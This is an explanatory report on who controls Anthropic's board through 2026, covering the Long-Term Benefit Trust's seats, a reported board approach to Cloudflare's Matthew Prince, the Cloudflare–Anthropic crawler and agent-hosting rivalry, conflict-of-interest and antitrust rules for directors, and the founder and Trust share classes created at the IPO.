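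Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, first counted Liddell as the fourth and then decided, after a suggestion from Stein-Perlman, that Daniela Amodei was more likely. loops assigned Liddell to the Trust by elimination, because the certificate in force in October 2026 gave the common stockholders two seats and the Amodeis would fill both. That evidence is somewhat better, but Anthropic had amended the certificate in September, and the April version may have divided the seats differently. If Daniela Amodei was the fourth, the Trust's majority depended on the company's own president, whose brother is its chief executive.

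*Anthropic*, The Information's chart of the company's leadership, still listed all seven directors when it was last updated on 18 May 2026 (Palazzolo, 2026). Kingston reported that Kreps stepped down on 22 May, citing Kreps's announcement on LinkedIn. The writer loops presumed that Kreps had a conflict of interest but offered no evidence. Prince's post appeared the same month, but no source connects it to Kreps's departure.

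Kreps's exit left six directors. On either theory about the fourth seat, three held Trust seats and three held stockholder seats, so the Trust had lost its majority after 38 days. As loops notes, the chief executive has a casting vote when the directors are tied, unless he has a conflict of interest. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could settle most questions on which the two groups disagreed while the seat was empty. He would presumably have no casting vote on his own dismissal, but a tie would still leave him in office. The trustees could restore the Trust's majority at any time by electing a replacement for Kreps.

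### Which seat Prince might have taken

The approach was most likely about a Trust seat, because those were the seats that were open. The Trust had one to fill between autumn 2023 and May 2024, and for much of 2024 and 2025 it had the right to fill more but had not done so. The trustees would have had to elect Prince to any of these seats, so an executive or recruiter who contacted him would have been gathering names for the trustees or hoping to persuade them. Management did not have to agree, but the trustees probably would not have insisted on someone the chief executive refused to work with.

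Prince also resembled the people the Trust chose. Like Kreps, he had co-founded a software company and still ran it, and like Narasimhan, he ran a publicly traded company. This only shows that he would have been an unsurprising candidate.

A stockholder seat would have been harder to find. The Amodeis and Razavi were on the board by late 2023 and stayed, so one of them would have had to leave, and the holders of that class of stock would have had to vote for Prince. A stockholder seat is more plausible if the approach came before 2023, when stockholders elected every director and the approach could only have concerned one of their seats. Muehlhauser's departure in 2024 may also have opened one, depending on who had elected him.

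The remaining possibility is that Prince was approached about a new seat. Anthropic enlarged the board from five to seven between May 2025 and April 2026, and someone may have had him in mind for one of the seats that Liddell and Narasimhan took. The certificate fixes how the seats are divided, so adding one would ordinarily require an amendment approved by the directors and then by the stockholders. An amendment that reduced the Trust's rights would also need the supermajorities described above. The trustees or the relevant stockholders could have elected Prince only after that.

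### The argument over whether the Trust is powerless

In 2024 Stein-Perlman argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the public had no good reason to believe the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. Stockholders could change the Trust without its consent, and Anthropic had not said how many of them it would take. It might take very few if Amazon and Google, two of its largest investors, held enough votes. Stockholders might never need to use this power, since trustees who knew about it could avoid provoking them. He also worried about a clause that lets the company and some long-standing stockholders "enforce" the Trust. He thought Anthropic would have published the details if they had made it look good.

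One commenter objected to the word "powerless." He would call the Trust powerless only if investors could trivially stop it from overriding their financial interests, for instance with a simple majority, and he put the chance of that below 5%. Stein-Perlman's supporters cited the OpenAI board's short-lived dismissal of Sam Altman as an example of a formal right that nobody can use. The commenter replied that the right was real because the dismissal could easily have succeeded in slightly different circumstances. Another commenter suggested that the reason for the secrecy might instead be that the trustees' powers were strong enough to frighten investors. Stein-Perlman doubted this, because Anthropic had sometimes boasted that the Trust's independence put investors off.

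The certificate settled part of the argument against Stein-Perlman. A simple majority of all votes is not enough, and Amazon and Google hold stock without voting rights. The enforcement clause was also fairly ordinary. Most trusts have beneficiaries who can go to court if the trustees misbehave. This one was set up for a purpose and has no beneficiaries, so Delaware law lets the agreement give that role to someone else. Stein-Perlman later wrote that he had heard the clause was normal, though he had not verified it, and that he tentatively found the voting thresholds "super reasonable." He still wanted Anthropic to publish the Trust Agreement.

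His point about deterrence has held up better, but the appointments up to May 2026 cannot test it. It concerns disputes that trustees avoid, which leave no public trace, and there is no sign that stockholders objected to any of these appointments.

The trustees' majority also had a limit that few people noticed at first. As loops points out, earlier versions of the certificate required the approval of either the preferred investors' director or 61% of the board for matters listed in a confidential agreement. Three directors out of five are 60%, and four out of seven are 57%, so the Trust's directors could not have passed those measures alone, even with all their seats filled. Nobody outside the company knows whether dismissing the chief executive was on the list. If it was, the majority gave the Trust much less power than it appeared to.

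#### Slow appointments

Critics also complained that the Trust took too long to use the powers it did have. The news site Vox had reported that the Trust would elect its first director in autumn 2023, but it did so in May 2024. From November 2024 it could elect three of the five directors, but it had announced only two by mid-2025. An Anthropic employee replied in an online discussion that the Trust had no deadline, and that critics were counting from the first day it could legally act. All five seats were full by then, and he thought it was fine to spend a few months finding the right person.

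He was right that the Trust missed no deadline. Anthropic had promised a Trust-elected majority within four years of 2023, and announced one in less than three. But the Trust had gained the right to a majority 17 months before that announcement, which is much longer than a few months. The Trust was also slow to fill its own seats. After Kreps left, Kingston counted three trustees in a body designed for five.

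#### Management's influence

The more serious complaint was that Anthropic's leaders had strong influence over the choice of directors. The same employee called the claim that the leaders controlled appointments "simply false". He wrote that the trustees might take the leaders' advice, but the Class T stock gave the Trust the right to appoint a majority, and changing that would need the Trust's consent or extremely difficult amendments. He added that the company consulted the trustees on changes to its safety policy and sent them reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before releasing it.

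His critics accepted nearly all of this as a description of formal power, but doubted that part-time trustees without their own staff would often disagree with the executives who knew the company best. One suggested that the Trust hire independent staff and have at least one full-time trustee. He also raised the idea of keeping management out of the search for directors until the trustees had decided, although he thought this might not be worth it.

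The appointments are consistent with both accounts. Daniela Amodei commented warmly on all four new directors, as a company president would whether or not she had chosen them. Their backgrounds suited a fast-growing business preparing for closer public scrutiny, but trustees with a duty to balance profit against the public good might want such people too. None of the four had a career in AI safety, which somewhat supports the critics, because Anthropic had said it expected the Trust to concern itself mainly with extreme risks, such as whether the company evaluates new models for catastrophic dangers. It would be stronger evidence of the trustees' independence if they had elected a director against management's wishes, or removed one for failing to stand up to management, but no such case had come to light by the end of May 2026.

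## Cloudflare and Anthropic as partners and rivals up to May 2026

Prince had the background of a typical Anthropic director, but his job at Cloudflare would have complicated a seat on its board. By late May 2026, Cloudflare was helping publishers block Anthropic's crawlers and competing with Anthropic to host AI agents, while supplying infrastructure for Anthropic's agent service.

### The dispute over crawling

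A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically. Publishers put up with search engines' crawlers because search results sent them readers, who saw advertisements or bought subscriptions. AI companies fetch pages to train models and answer questions, but someone who gets an answer from a chatbot has less reason to visit the site the answer came from.

On 1 July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers on websites new to its network unless the owner allowed them. It also began testing a system that lets sites quote crawlers a price for a page and deliver it only if the crawler's operator agrees to pay. Site owners could already use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away, but crawlers can ignore it. Cloudflare can enforce the owner's choice because requests reach its servers first.

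Prince justified the change by arguing that AI companies took far more from websites than they gave back. Cloudflare wrote that traffic was 750 times harder to get from OpenAI than from "the Google of old," and 30,000 times harder to get from Anthropic. Prince later raised the figure for Anthropic to 65,000.

These comparisons appear to rest on what Cloudflare calls the crawl-to-refer ratio, the number of pages a company's crawlers fetch for each visitor it sends. Belson and Rhea explain the calculation in *The crawl before the fall… of referrals*. Cloudflare counts the web pages that a company's crawlers requested from sites on its network and divides that by the number of page requests whose "Referer" header, a line in which a browser usually names the site the user came from, points to that company. For 19–26 June 2025 the ratio was 70,900 to 1 for Anthropic and 0.1 to 1 for the French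 company Mistral, which sent ten visitors for each page it crawled. Belson and Rhea write that older search crawlers scanned a site's content a couple of times or less per visitor. Multiplying two pages per visitor by 30,000 gives 60,000, fairly close to Anthropic's measured ratio.

The biggest weakness, which Belson and Rhea disclosed themselves, is that links opened from Claude's own app carry no Referer header, so Cloudflare misses those visitors and may overstate the ratio by an unknown amount. Suppose Anthropic fetched 709,000 pages and sent ten visitors whom Cloudflare could identify, a ratio of 70,900 to 1. If its apps sent another hundred, the true ratio would be about 6,400 to 1. That would still be far above Google's ratio, which Cloudflare put at roughly 14 to 1 that month.

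Anthropic does not appear to have responded publicly to the figures, but others have criticised how people use them. Search Engine Journal found seven different ratios for Anthropic, from 70,900 down to 2,237, published within about 13 months and all attributed to Cloudflare. Many of the differences come from the period measured. The ratio also combines crawlers that collect training data with those that fetch a page because a user asked a question. PPC Land notes that training crawlers cannot send visitors to a site, and that training made up about 80% of AI crawling in the year to August 2025. A high ratio may therefore mean that a company was crawling heavily for training data. Publishers may still resent that, but it is weak evidence of how well the company's chatbot credits them.

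The figures for Anthropic also fell quickly. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* gives a ratio of 286,000 pages crawled to 1 visitor sent for January 2025 and 38,000 to 1 for July. By April 2026 the ratio was 8,800 to 1, according to newscontroller's *The most 'ethical' AI company might also be the web's biggest freeloader* (2026). Against the same rough baseline of two pages per visitor for the old Google, Anthropic was then crawling about 4,400 times as many pages for each visitor it sent. SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026) later put Anthropic at 484 to 1, below OpenAI for the first time, partly because links from ChatGPT had stopped identifying where the visitor came from. A technical change to links can therefore change the ranking even if no company crawls less. Prince was probably right that Anthropic crawled far more pages than it sent visitors, but his multiples were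 much too precise for the data behind them.

### Managed Agents and the fall in Cloudflare's shares

The two companies became more direct competitors on 8 April 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Managed Agents. An AI agent is a program in which a model carries out a task over many steps, running code and using other software. That code needs computers to run on, and Cloudflare had spent two years promoting its own network for this, with a set of tools for building agents and Workers AI, a service for running AI models.

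With Managed Agents, a developer chooses the Claude model, instructions, tools and permissions, and Anthropic runs the rest, so the developer no longer needs a company like Cloudflare to host the agent. According to webhosting.today, each session gets its own disposable Linux container, a closed-off environment for running code, and Anthropic saves the agent's progress and recovers it after a crash. The price was $0.08 per hour of running time, or about $58 a month for an agent that runs continuously, plus the usual charges for the model.

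Cloudflare's shares fell about 11% during the next day's trading. They recovered slightly to close at $193.14, down 8.6%, according to StatMuse.

One explanation for the fall in Cloudflare's share price was that Prince's trusts had sold about $33 million of shares on 6–8 April. Phillips (2026) rejected this in *The Real Reason Cloudflare Is Down 11% Today* because the sales followed a plan Prince had adopted in February 2025, and blamed Managed Agents instead. Phillips disclosed that Cloudflare was his second-largest holding, which gave him a reason to play down bad news about its management, but the date of the plan supports his view of the sales.

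An outage at Cloudflare's Philadelphia data centre began at 14:41 UTC, too late to be the main cause of the stock's fall. By 14:30, the stock was at $199.50 and about two-thirds of the day's loss had already occurred, according to StatMuse's hourly prices.

Reuters' *US software stocks fall as Anthropic’s new AI model revives disruption fears* (2026) pointed to a different Anthropic announcement. The company had limited access to its Claude Mythos model to around 40 companies because the model had found thousands of security flaws in widely used software. Investors took this as a threat to software companies generally, and Cloudflare's shares fell alongside those of security firms such as Okta and CrowdStrike. Suresh (2026), in *NET Stock Heads For Worst Drop In Over 2 Years*, reported that an analyst at the brokerage BTIG thought investors had misread the announcement, since greater cyber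 risk should increase demand for security products.

The wider market helps separate the two Anthropic explanations. According to Bloomberg's *Software Slumps Anew With Growth Hopes ‘Dashed on the Rocks’* (2026), a large fund of software shares fell 3.9% that day and an index of companies selling software by subscription fell 4.8%. Roughly half of Cloudflare's loss therefore matched the fall across its industry. Managed Agents is a plausible cause of the rest, although Cloudflare's shares may be more volatile than most.

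Trading on 10 April gives that explanation some support. Cloudflare fell by more than another 13% during the day, while webhosting.today (2026) reported losses of about 18% at Fastly and 12% at Akamai, which run similar networks and had also hoped to host agents. But the general worry about software remained, and nobody can say exactly how much of the losses each of Anthropic's announcements caused.

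### The partnership of 19 May

Six weeks after the launch, Cloudflare (2026) announced that Managed Agents could run their code on its network. Anthropic would still run the loop in which Claude reads what has happened so far and chooses the next action, and Cloudflare would carry out that action.

When a session starts, Anthropic sends an automatic message to a small program in the customer's Cloudflare account. Cloudflare's *Run Claude Managed Agents in a sandbox* describes how the program then opens a separate sandbox for that session, where code cannot reach other systems unless the customer allows it. The program also limits where the sandbox may send data, saves the agent's work while the session is idle, and closes the sandbox when the session ends.

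For example, a company might ask an agent to find out why its billing software keeps failing a test. Claude, running at Anthropic, calls for the test to be run. The sandbox at Cloudflare runs it and returns the error message, which Claude uses to choose which file to open. The billing code can stay in an environment the company controls, but anything Claude reads still has to reach Anthropic.

Customers can choose between two kinds of sandbox. One is a small virtual computer with its own Linux system, which suits an agent that builds whole applications. The other is an isolate, a much lighter compartment that starts in milliseconds. Cloudflare argues that giving every agent a full virtual computer would waste money if customers ran very large numbers of agents.

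The deal gave Cloudflare a share of the business it had risked losing to Managed Agents, but it was not exclusive. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* names Daytona, Modal and Vercel as alternative providers, and customers could also use their own machines or stay with Anthropic's containers. Cloudflare therefore still competed with Anthropic for customers who were choosing where to run their agents, and became its partner when they chose Cloudflare's sandbox. Nothing connects the partnership to the approach about the board.

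### What a director of one company owes while running another

A director owes a company a duty of loyalty, which includes putting its interests first and keeping its secrets. A chief executive owes the same duty to their own company. The two duties usually do not conflict. The head of a drug company, for example, can vote on Anthropic's budget without affecting drug prices. But Prince, as Cloudflare's chief executive, would have faced a conflict in any decision about agents, crawlers or network suppliers.

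Prince would also have had a large personal stake. Phillips put his holding at 7.7% of Cloudflare, or more than 26 million shares. Those shares lost roughly $470 million in value on 9 April. With that much money at risk, even a director who tried hard to be fair would find it difficult to vote on the next version of Managed Agents.

The standard remedy is recusal, in which the director discloses the conflict, receives no papers on the matter, and leaves the room while the others discuss it and vote. This works well for an occasional transaction. For example, Moadel (2026) reported in *Akamai Surges 15% on $11.6B Anthropic Cloud Deal* that Anthropic had agreed an $11.6 billion cloud deal with Akamai in September 2026. As a director, Prince could have recused himself from the decision to pay that sum to one of his main competitors.

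Recusal works much less well when the conflict is about strategy, because a chief executive cannot recuse himself from running his own company. Suppose Prince had been a director and had learned in March 2026 that Managed Agents would launch in April. He could not have told anyone at Cloudflare, but he would still have had to decide how much Cloudflare should spend on hosting agents. He could not have forgotten the plan when making that decision, and using what he knew would have betrayed Anthropic. To avoid this, Anthropic would have had to keep the plan from him, and somebody there would have needed a good idea of what Cloudflare was planning to judge what was sensitive.

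Prince could also have been accused of insider trading if he had sold Cloudflare shares just before a launch that he knew might hurt their price. The plan from February 2025 would probably have protected him if he had adopted it before learning of the launch, but he could not safely have adopted a new one while he had that knowledge.

Limits on outside board seats would have been a smaller obstacle. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis advise large investors on how to vote at company meetings. ISS generally objects when a serving chief executive sits on more than two outside boards, and Glass Lewis when an executive sits on more than one. Both count only public companies, so a seat at Anthropic would not have counted until Anthropic listed its shares. Even then, a single outside seat would have been within both limits.

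### When antitrust law forbids the overlap

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US antitrust law of 1914, forbids one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations. Recusal is no defence, because the ban applies whether or not the person misuses the position. It would cover Prince as Cloudflare's chief executive even if he had no seat on Cloudflare's board.

The U.S. Code sets two conditions. The corporations must be competitors, such that an agreement between them to stop competing would break antitrust law. Each must also have capital, surplus and undivided profits, roughly its net worth, above a threshold that the Federal Trade Commission adjusts every year. The threshold for 2026 is $54,402,000.

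An overlap that meets both conditions is still lawful if the competing sales are small. "Competing sales" here means a company's revenue, in its last completed financial year, from products that compete with the other company's. Any one of three exceptions is enough:

- either company's competing sales are below $5,440,200 (the 2026 figure);
- either company's competing sales are below 2% of its own total sales;
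- each company's competing sales are below 4% of its own total sales.

The following figures are invented. Company C has total sales of $2,000 million and Company A has $10,000 million. Both companies are well above the net-worth threshold.

| Invented case | C's competing sales | A's competing sales | Can one person serve both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 million (1.5%) | $500 million (5%) | Yes, because C is below 2% |
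| 2 | $60 million (3%) | $300 million (3%) | Yes, because both are below 4% |
| 3 | $60 million (3%) | $500 million (5%) | No |

The dollar exception makes no difference for companies this large, since 2% of C's sales is already $40 million. The director in the second case could also end up in the third just because A's product sold well. The law lets a director who was eligible when elected stay for up to a year after the change that made the overlap unlawful.

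Managed Agents would probably not have barred Prince from Anthropic's board under Section 8 in May 2026, because the product did not exist in 2025, the last completed financial year, and so had no sales to count. Workers AI is harder to assess. Cloudflare had been using it to sell access to other developers' models while Anthropic sold access to Claude, and a regulator might have called that competition. Cloudflare's forecast for 2026 implies sales of about $2.17 billion in 2025, so the overlap would have been exempt if Workers AI brought in less than about $43 million, but its actual revenue does not appear to be public. The question would have become more serious in 2027, once Managed Agents had sales to count.

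### Schmidt at Apple and Krieger at Figma

The time that Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, spent on Apple's board shows how such a conflict can grow. He joined in August 2006, when Google's products barely competed with Apple's. Phones running Google's Android software appeared in 2008, and in July 2009 Google announced an operating system for computers. By then, Schmidt was leaving the room when Apple's directors discussed the iPhone, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Google And Apple Not Off The Hook*.

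Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive, resigned from Apple's board on 3 August 2009. Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, praised him as a director but said in Apple (2009) that he would be much less useful on the board because he would have to recuse himself from "even larger portions of our meetings" as Google entered Apple's core businesses.

The FTC said it had been investigating the two boards for some time, and it commended the companies for recognising the problem. It continued to look at Arthur Levinson, the former head of the biotechnology company Genentech, who sat on both boards but ran neither company. He left Google's board in October. The FTC never had to prove its case in court, so the episode does not settle how much two companies can compete before they can no longer share a director. It does suggest that a large company will usually give up a director rather than fight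 to keep one.

In a more recent case, the Anthropic executive Mike Krieger resigned from the board of the design software company Figma with immediate effect on 14 April 2026, only weeks before Prince's post. Figma's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) says only that he had no disagreement with the company. The Information compared his departure to Schmidt's, which implies that competition was the reason, but the filing does not confirm this.

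### What the seat would have offered and cost

Prince has not explained his refusal, so these are general considerations for a chief executive in his position and not his reported reasons.

A board seat would have given Prince a vote on who ran Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, and on decisions that affect far more people than its shareholders. He would have seen the company's finances, its plans and its reasons for releasing or holding back a model, most of which outsiders learn late or never. He could have pressed for the clear rules and accountability that he had long said powerful companies needed. Directors often have the most influence in discussions before a vote, and the Amodeis might have taken an experienced founder's advice seriously.

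As a director, Prince would have had limited influence on the subjects he knew best. He could have argued about model safety or executive pay, but would have had to leave when the board discussed how Anthropic should treat publishers, his main public complaint about the company. He could press that complaint more freely from outside the board.

That freedom also mattered to Cloudflare's business. Publishers relied on the company to block or charge Anthropic's crawlers, and they might reasonably have wondered whether it would treat those crawlers as firmly as OpenAI's if its chief executive were an Anthropic director. Other AI developers might have worried that Cloudflare would favour Claude. Phillips and webhosting.today both considered Cloudflare's ability to work with any company's models one of its best defences against Managed Agents. A seat on one developer's board would have weakened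 that defence even if Prince had behaved perfectly.

Serving on the board would also have taken time. Directors of large companies often spend a couple of hundred hours a year on the work, and more when something goes wrong. Prince had little time to spare that spring. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare beats on earnings* (2026) reported on 7 May that quarterly revenue had risen 34% to $639.8 million, but that the shares had fallen more than 16% in late trading after a weak forecast and the announcement of the job cuts.

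Most of these drawbacks depend on when the approach came. In 2022 Cloudflare had no dispute with Anthropic over crawlers, and Anthropic had no service for hosting agents, so a board seat would have been much easier to accept. Schmidt's seat on Apple's board must have looked similarly safe in 2006, and he kept it for three years.

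## Who has controlled Anthropic's board since May 2026

The seat that Jay Kreps gave up on 22 May was still empty on 7 October, so for at least four and a half months the Trust did not fully use its right to elect most of Anthropic's directors. In November the company sold shares to the public under new voting rules that preserved that right and gave the seven co-founders control of nearly every other stockholder vote.

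### Trustees and directors who joined or left

In late May the Trust had three members: Neil Buddy Shah, Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* (Stan, 2026) reported on 9 July that Ben Bernanke had become the fourth. Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, from 2006 to 2014, and later won a Nobel Prize for research on banks and financial crises. In its announcement, Anthropic called the trustees independent of management and investors because they own no Anthropic stock, take no share of its profits and are paid only for their time.

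Cuéllar left less than four weeks later. On 4 August Anthropic made him its first chief global affairs officer, reporting to Daniela Amodei (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*). He had been a trustee when the Trust elected Vas Narasimhan to the board in April, so he had helped choose the people who oversee his new boss.

Cuéllar's move from the Trust to a job at Anthropic exposes a weakness in the Trust's independence. Trustees cannot profit from Anthropic's stock, but one who hopes for a senior job at the company has a reason not to annoy the people who could offer it. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient with management while he was a trustee, and a former judge who had run a foreign policy institute was an obvious candidate for the job. However, Anthropic did not say when it first discussed the job with him, so outsiders cannot tell whether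 he took part in the Trust's decisions while considering it. A waiting period between the two roles would help, but the Trust either has no such rule or waived it.

Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, joined the Trust in October. He also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology. His arrival brought the Trust back to four members, and Kahn reported that the fifth seat had been open since Cuéllar left. Shah is still the only trustee Anthropic's board selected.

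The board changed less. On 7 October loops listed the same six directors who had remained when Kreps left. Anthropic does not appear to have announced a successor to him by early December. Since the share sale, it has had to disclose any new director promptly, so an appointment would be hard to miss.

### Who votes on what

The Information first reported that Anthropic was preparing shares with extra votes for its founders. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* gives the likely reason, which is that Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company. Dina (2026) reported in *‘Pledged to donate 80% of our wealth’* that in late September Anthropic was asking its existing shareholders to approve the plan. The S-1 of 26 October gave the details.

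Anthropic amended the S-1 several times before the sale. An early November amendment added third-quarter results and new text on AI safety (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, set a price range of $70 to $78 a share and described the same division of control as the original filing. Anthropic then sold the shares at $83 and raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News called a record in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

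The company now has five classes of common stock:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and other stockholders | One per share on general matters, but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company the seven founders own (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors the Trust does not choose | No |
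| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Election and removal of a majority of directors | No |

Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the Class F and Class T shares control different votes. On a board of seven, the Trust elects four directors and Founder LLC can decide who fills the other three seats. Dina had reported that the founders' seats would rise from two to three. The third appears to be the seat Razavi held, which investors with preferred stock used to fill.

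Public shareholders can vote on those three seats and on other matters put to stockholders generally, such as shareholder proposals, but they cannot outvote the founders. If every owner of Class A stock opposed a candidate whom Founder LLC supported, the candidate would still win by 50.1% to 49.9%. Selling more Class A stock does not change those proportions. Anthropic warned in the S-1 that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote.

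The founders' financial stake is much smaller than their voting power. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. That implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares, so the seven founders together own about a tenth of Anthropic.

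Public shareholders gain influence if the founders disagree. As long as all seven belong to Founder LLC, four must agree on how to vote the Class F share. If no majority forms, the share's votes generally split in proportion to the Class A votes. For example, if the founders are deadlocked over a proposal that Class A holders favour by 60% to 40%, the Class F votes also split 60–40, and the proposal gets 60% of the total. Class A holders other than the founders could decide such a vote, although the founders' own Class A shares would count too.

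### When the founders lose control

The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have been in Founder LLC for 90 days straight, so five would have to leave before that period could begin. If only three remained, two of them would form a majority and could control 50.1% of Anthropic's general vote.

All seven founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, but this will not end their control either. Lichtenberg writes that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over the Class F vote. For a founder with 240 million shares, the remaining 2% would be 4.8 million shares, a tiny part of Anthropic worth about $400 million at the sale price.

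Once the founders' share is gone, ordinary Class A holders will fill the seats that the Trust does not. The board will also divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Companies once commonly used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers, because a buyer who wins one annual election gets only about a third of the seats. Most large American companies now elect every director each year.

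The staggered terms will add little protection as long as the Trust elects most of the board, because even someone who bought every Class A share could fill only three of the seven seats. The terms would matter much more if the Trust lost that power. The power has no expiry date, but Anthropic has planned for its loss. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose even if the Class T stock passed to someone with no commitment to the company's mission.

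### How directors are nominated and judged independent

The trustees choose the candidates for the Trust's seats. For the other seats, a listed company usually relies on a nominating committee of independent directors. Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company", in which a single holder or group has more than half the votes for electing directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board, and it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

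Her place on the committee probably changes little for the three stockholder seats, since she and the other founders can already decide those elections. The greater concern is any influence she has over the Trust's candidates. The trustees don't need the committee's approval, but they may still rely on its suggestions. Anthropic also names her as chairperson of the board, which normally means she runs its meetings. Hastings is the lead independent director, a role that usually serves as a check on a chair who works for the company.

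On Nasdaq, the board judges whether a director is independent, meaning free of relationships that would interfere with their judgment. But the rules automatically rule out anyone who has worked for the company in the past three years, which excludes both Amodeis, and anyone who runs a business that receives more than 5% of its revenue from the company. Matthew Prince could have been a director regardless, but he would not have counted as independent if Anthropic's payments to Cloudflare had exceeded about $108 million in 2025.

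### Removing the chief executive

If the trustees concluded that Dario Amodei should no longer run Anthropic, they could not dismiss him themselves. They would have to work through the board, because Anthropic states in its S-1 that they have no authority over daily management or strategy.

1. The trustees elect someone to the vacant seat, giving the Trust four of seven directors. Neither the founders nor any other stockholder has to agree.
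2. The four Trust-elected directors vote to dismiss Amodei. A simple majority of the board is ordinarily enough, so the other three directors cannot stop them. If one of the four refuses, the trustees may replace that director.
3. The same four votes are enough to appoint a new chief executive.
4. Amodei remains a director unless stockholders remove him, because he holds a stockholder seat. Founder LLC would decide that vote.

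Four directors out of seven would not have been enough to meet an older 61% rule for certain confidential matters, but that rule seems to have gone. According to loops, the certificate that Anthropic adopted in September no longer contained it.

If the trustees skipped the first step, the board could split three to three, which would leave Amodei in office. If he recused himself, the Trust's side would win three to two, but he would have little reason to do so if he expected that result.

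Winning the vote might not settle the matter. Sam Altman returned to OpenAI in 2023 after most of the staff threatened to leave. Anthropic's founders could also try to change the Trust's powers.

### Changing the Trust's powers

Consider a proposal to let the Trust elect only three of the seven directors. Besides the usual approval by the directors and then the stockholders, Delaware law gives a class of stock a separate vote if the change would harm its special rights. In this case, the following would have to agree:

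- a majority of the directors, which on a full board must include at least one whom the Trust elected;
- Founder LLC, whose 50.1% decides the general stockholder vote;
- the Trust, as the only holder of Class T stock.

Employees might also have to agree, because Class E stock gives them a vote on certain protections. Public shareholders could not pass the change against the founders' wishes, or block it if the founders were united.

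Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust if it refuses. To do so, a majority of the founders would have to agree on the Class F vote, and enough employees would have to support them through Class E.

Under the ordinary amendment procedure, the Trust could block an override by refusing its class vote, and the directors it elected could decline to put the proposal to stockholders. An override that bypassed the trustees would therefore have to rely on a term already in the certificate or the Trust's governing agreement. Anthropic has long said that some stockholder supermajority could change the Trust without the trustees, so such a provision would not be new.

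The group that can use the override appears to have changed. Fortune (2026) described a paper's case for preferring Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's, which was that a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust, so outsiders with money at stake could end a failed experiment. But if the founders and employees now hold the override, outside investors can no longer use it against the founders' wishes, and the paper's reason for preferring Anthropic's structure is much weaker.

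The employees may be a better check than they first appear, because they know more about the company than outside investors do and many presumably joined for its mission. But the founders are their bosses, and at OpenAI in 2023 most employees sided with the chief executive against the board. If Anthropic's staff did the same, their votes would strengthen the founders just when the trustees were trying to restrain them.

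### Protection from investors and accountability to outsiders

Anthropic mainly argues that investors seeking quick returns should not be able to push it away from its mission. The company said in the S-1 that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It has also long worried about authoritarian governments or criminals gaining control of AI, which is a reason to make the company hard to buy.

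This argument supports the Trust better than it supports the founders' share. The Trust's majority already prevents investors from taking over the board, and a merger ordinarily needs the board's approval before stockholders vote. The Class F share gives the founders control over the remaining seats and general votes, and apparently a role in overruling the Trust, so it protects them from the trustees as well as from investors. A supporter could reply that the trustees may make mistakes too, and that people who have spent years on AI safety should be able to correct them. That reply is reasonable, but it concerns who has the best judgment rather than the risk from short-term investors.

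The founders' pledged donations are a better argument for the special share. With ordinary stock, giving away 80% of their shares would also give away 80% of their votes, so a founder who wanted to keep influence would have a reason to keep the money. The Class F share removes that reason. Dario Amodei has written that he worries about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", and the pledges address that problem but not the concentration of power.

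Critics cited by Kahn object that the structure gives public shareholders little say over the company's direction. But buyers knew the terms and bought anyway. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, 34% above the sale price. Unequal voting rights are also common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with two classes had beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class had trailed by 2.4 points.

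Those returns do not show that founder control helps a company. Founders whose companies are already doing well can demand better terms from investors, so stronger companies may be more likely to have two classes of stock. The returns also measure only what shareholders earned, which is just part of what a public benefit corporation is supposed to consider.

Popular AI raises the broader concern that a small group's judgments about safety, access and acceptable uses may shape Claude for years. People who use Claude or lose work because of it have no vote. Anthropic answers that the founders do not choose most of the directors, and that every director must weigh the interests of people the company affects. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* also quotes the company's claim to have a "low-ego, truth-seeking" culture, which may be true, but people outside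 the company cannot enforce that culture.

Going public made the directors' duty easier to enforce. Shareholders previously needed 2% of the stock to sue, which was worth about $19 billion at the company's May valuation. Delaware law lets shareholders of a listed company sue with 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the sale price, $2 million is about 24,000 shares. The improvement is modest because the other limits on such lawsuits remain.

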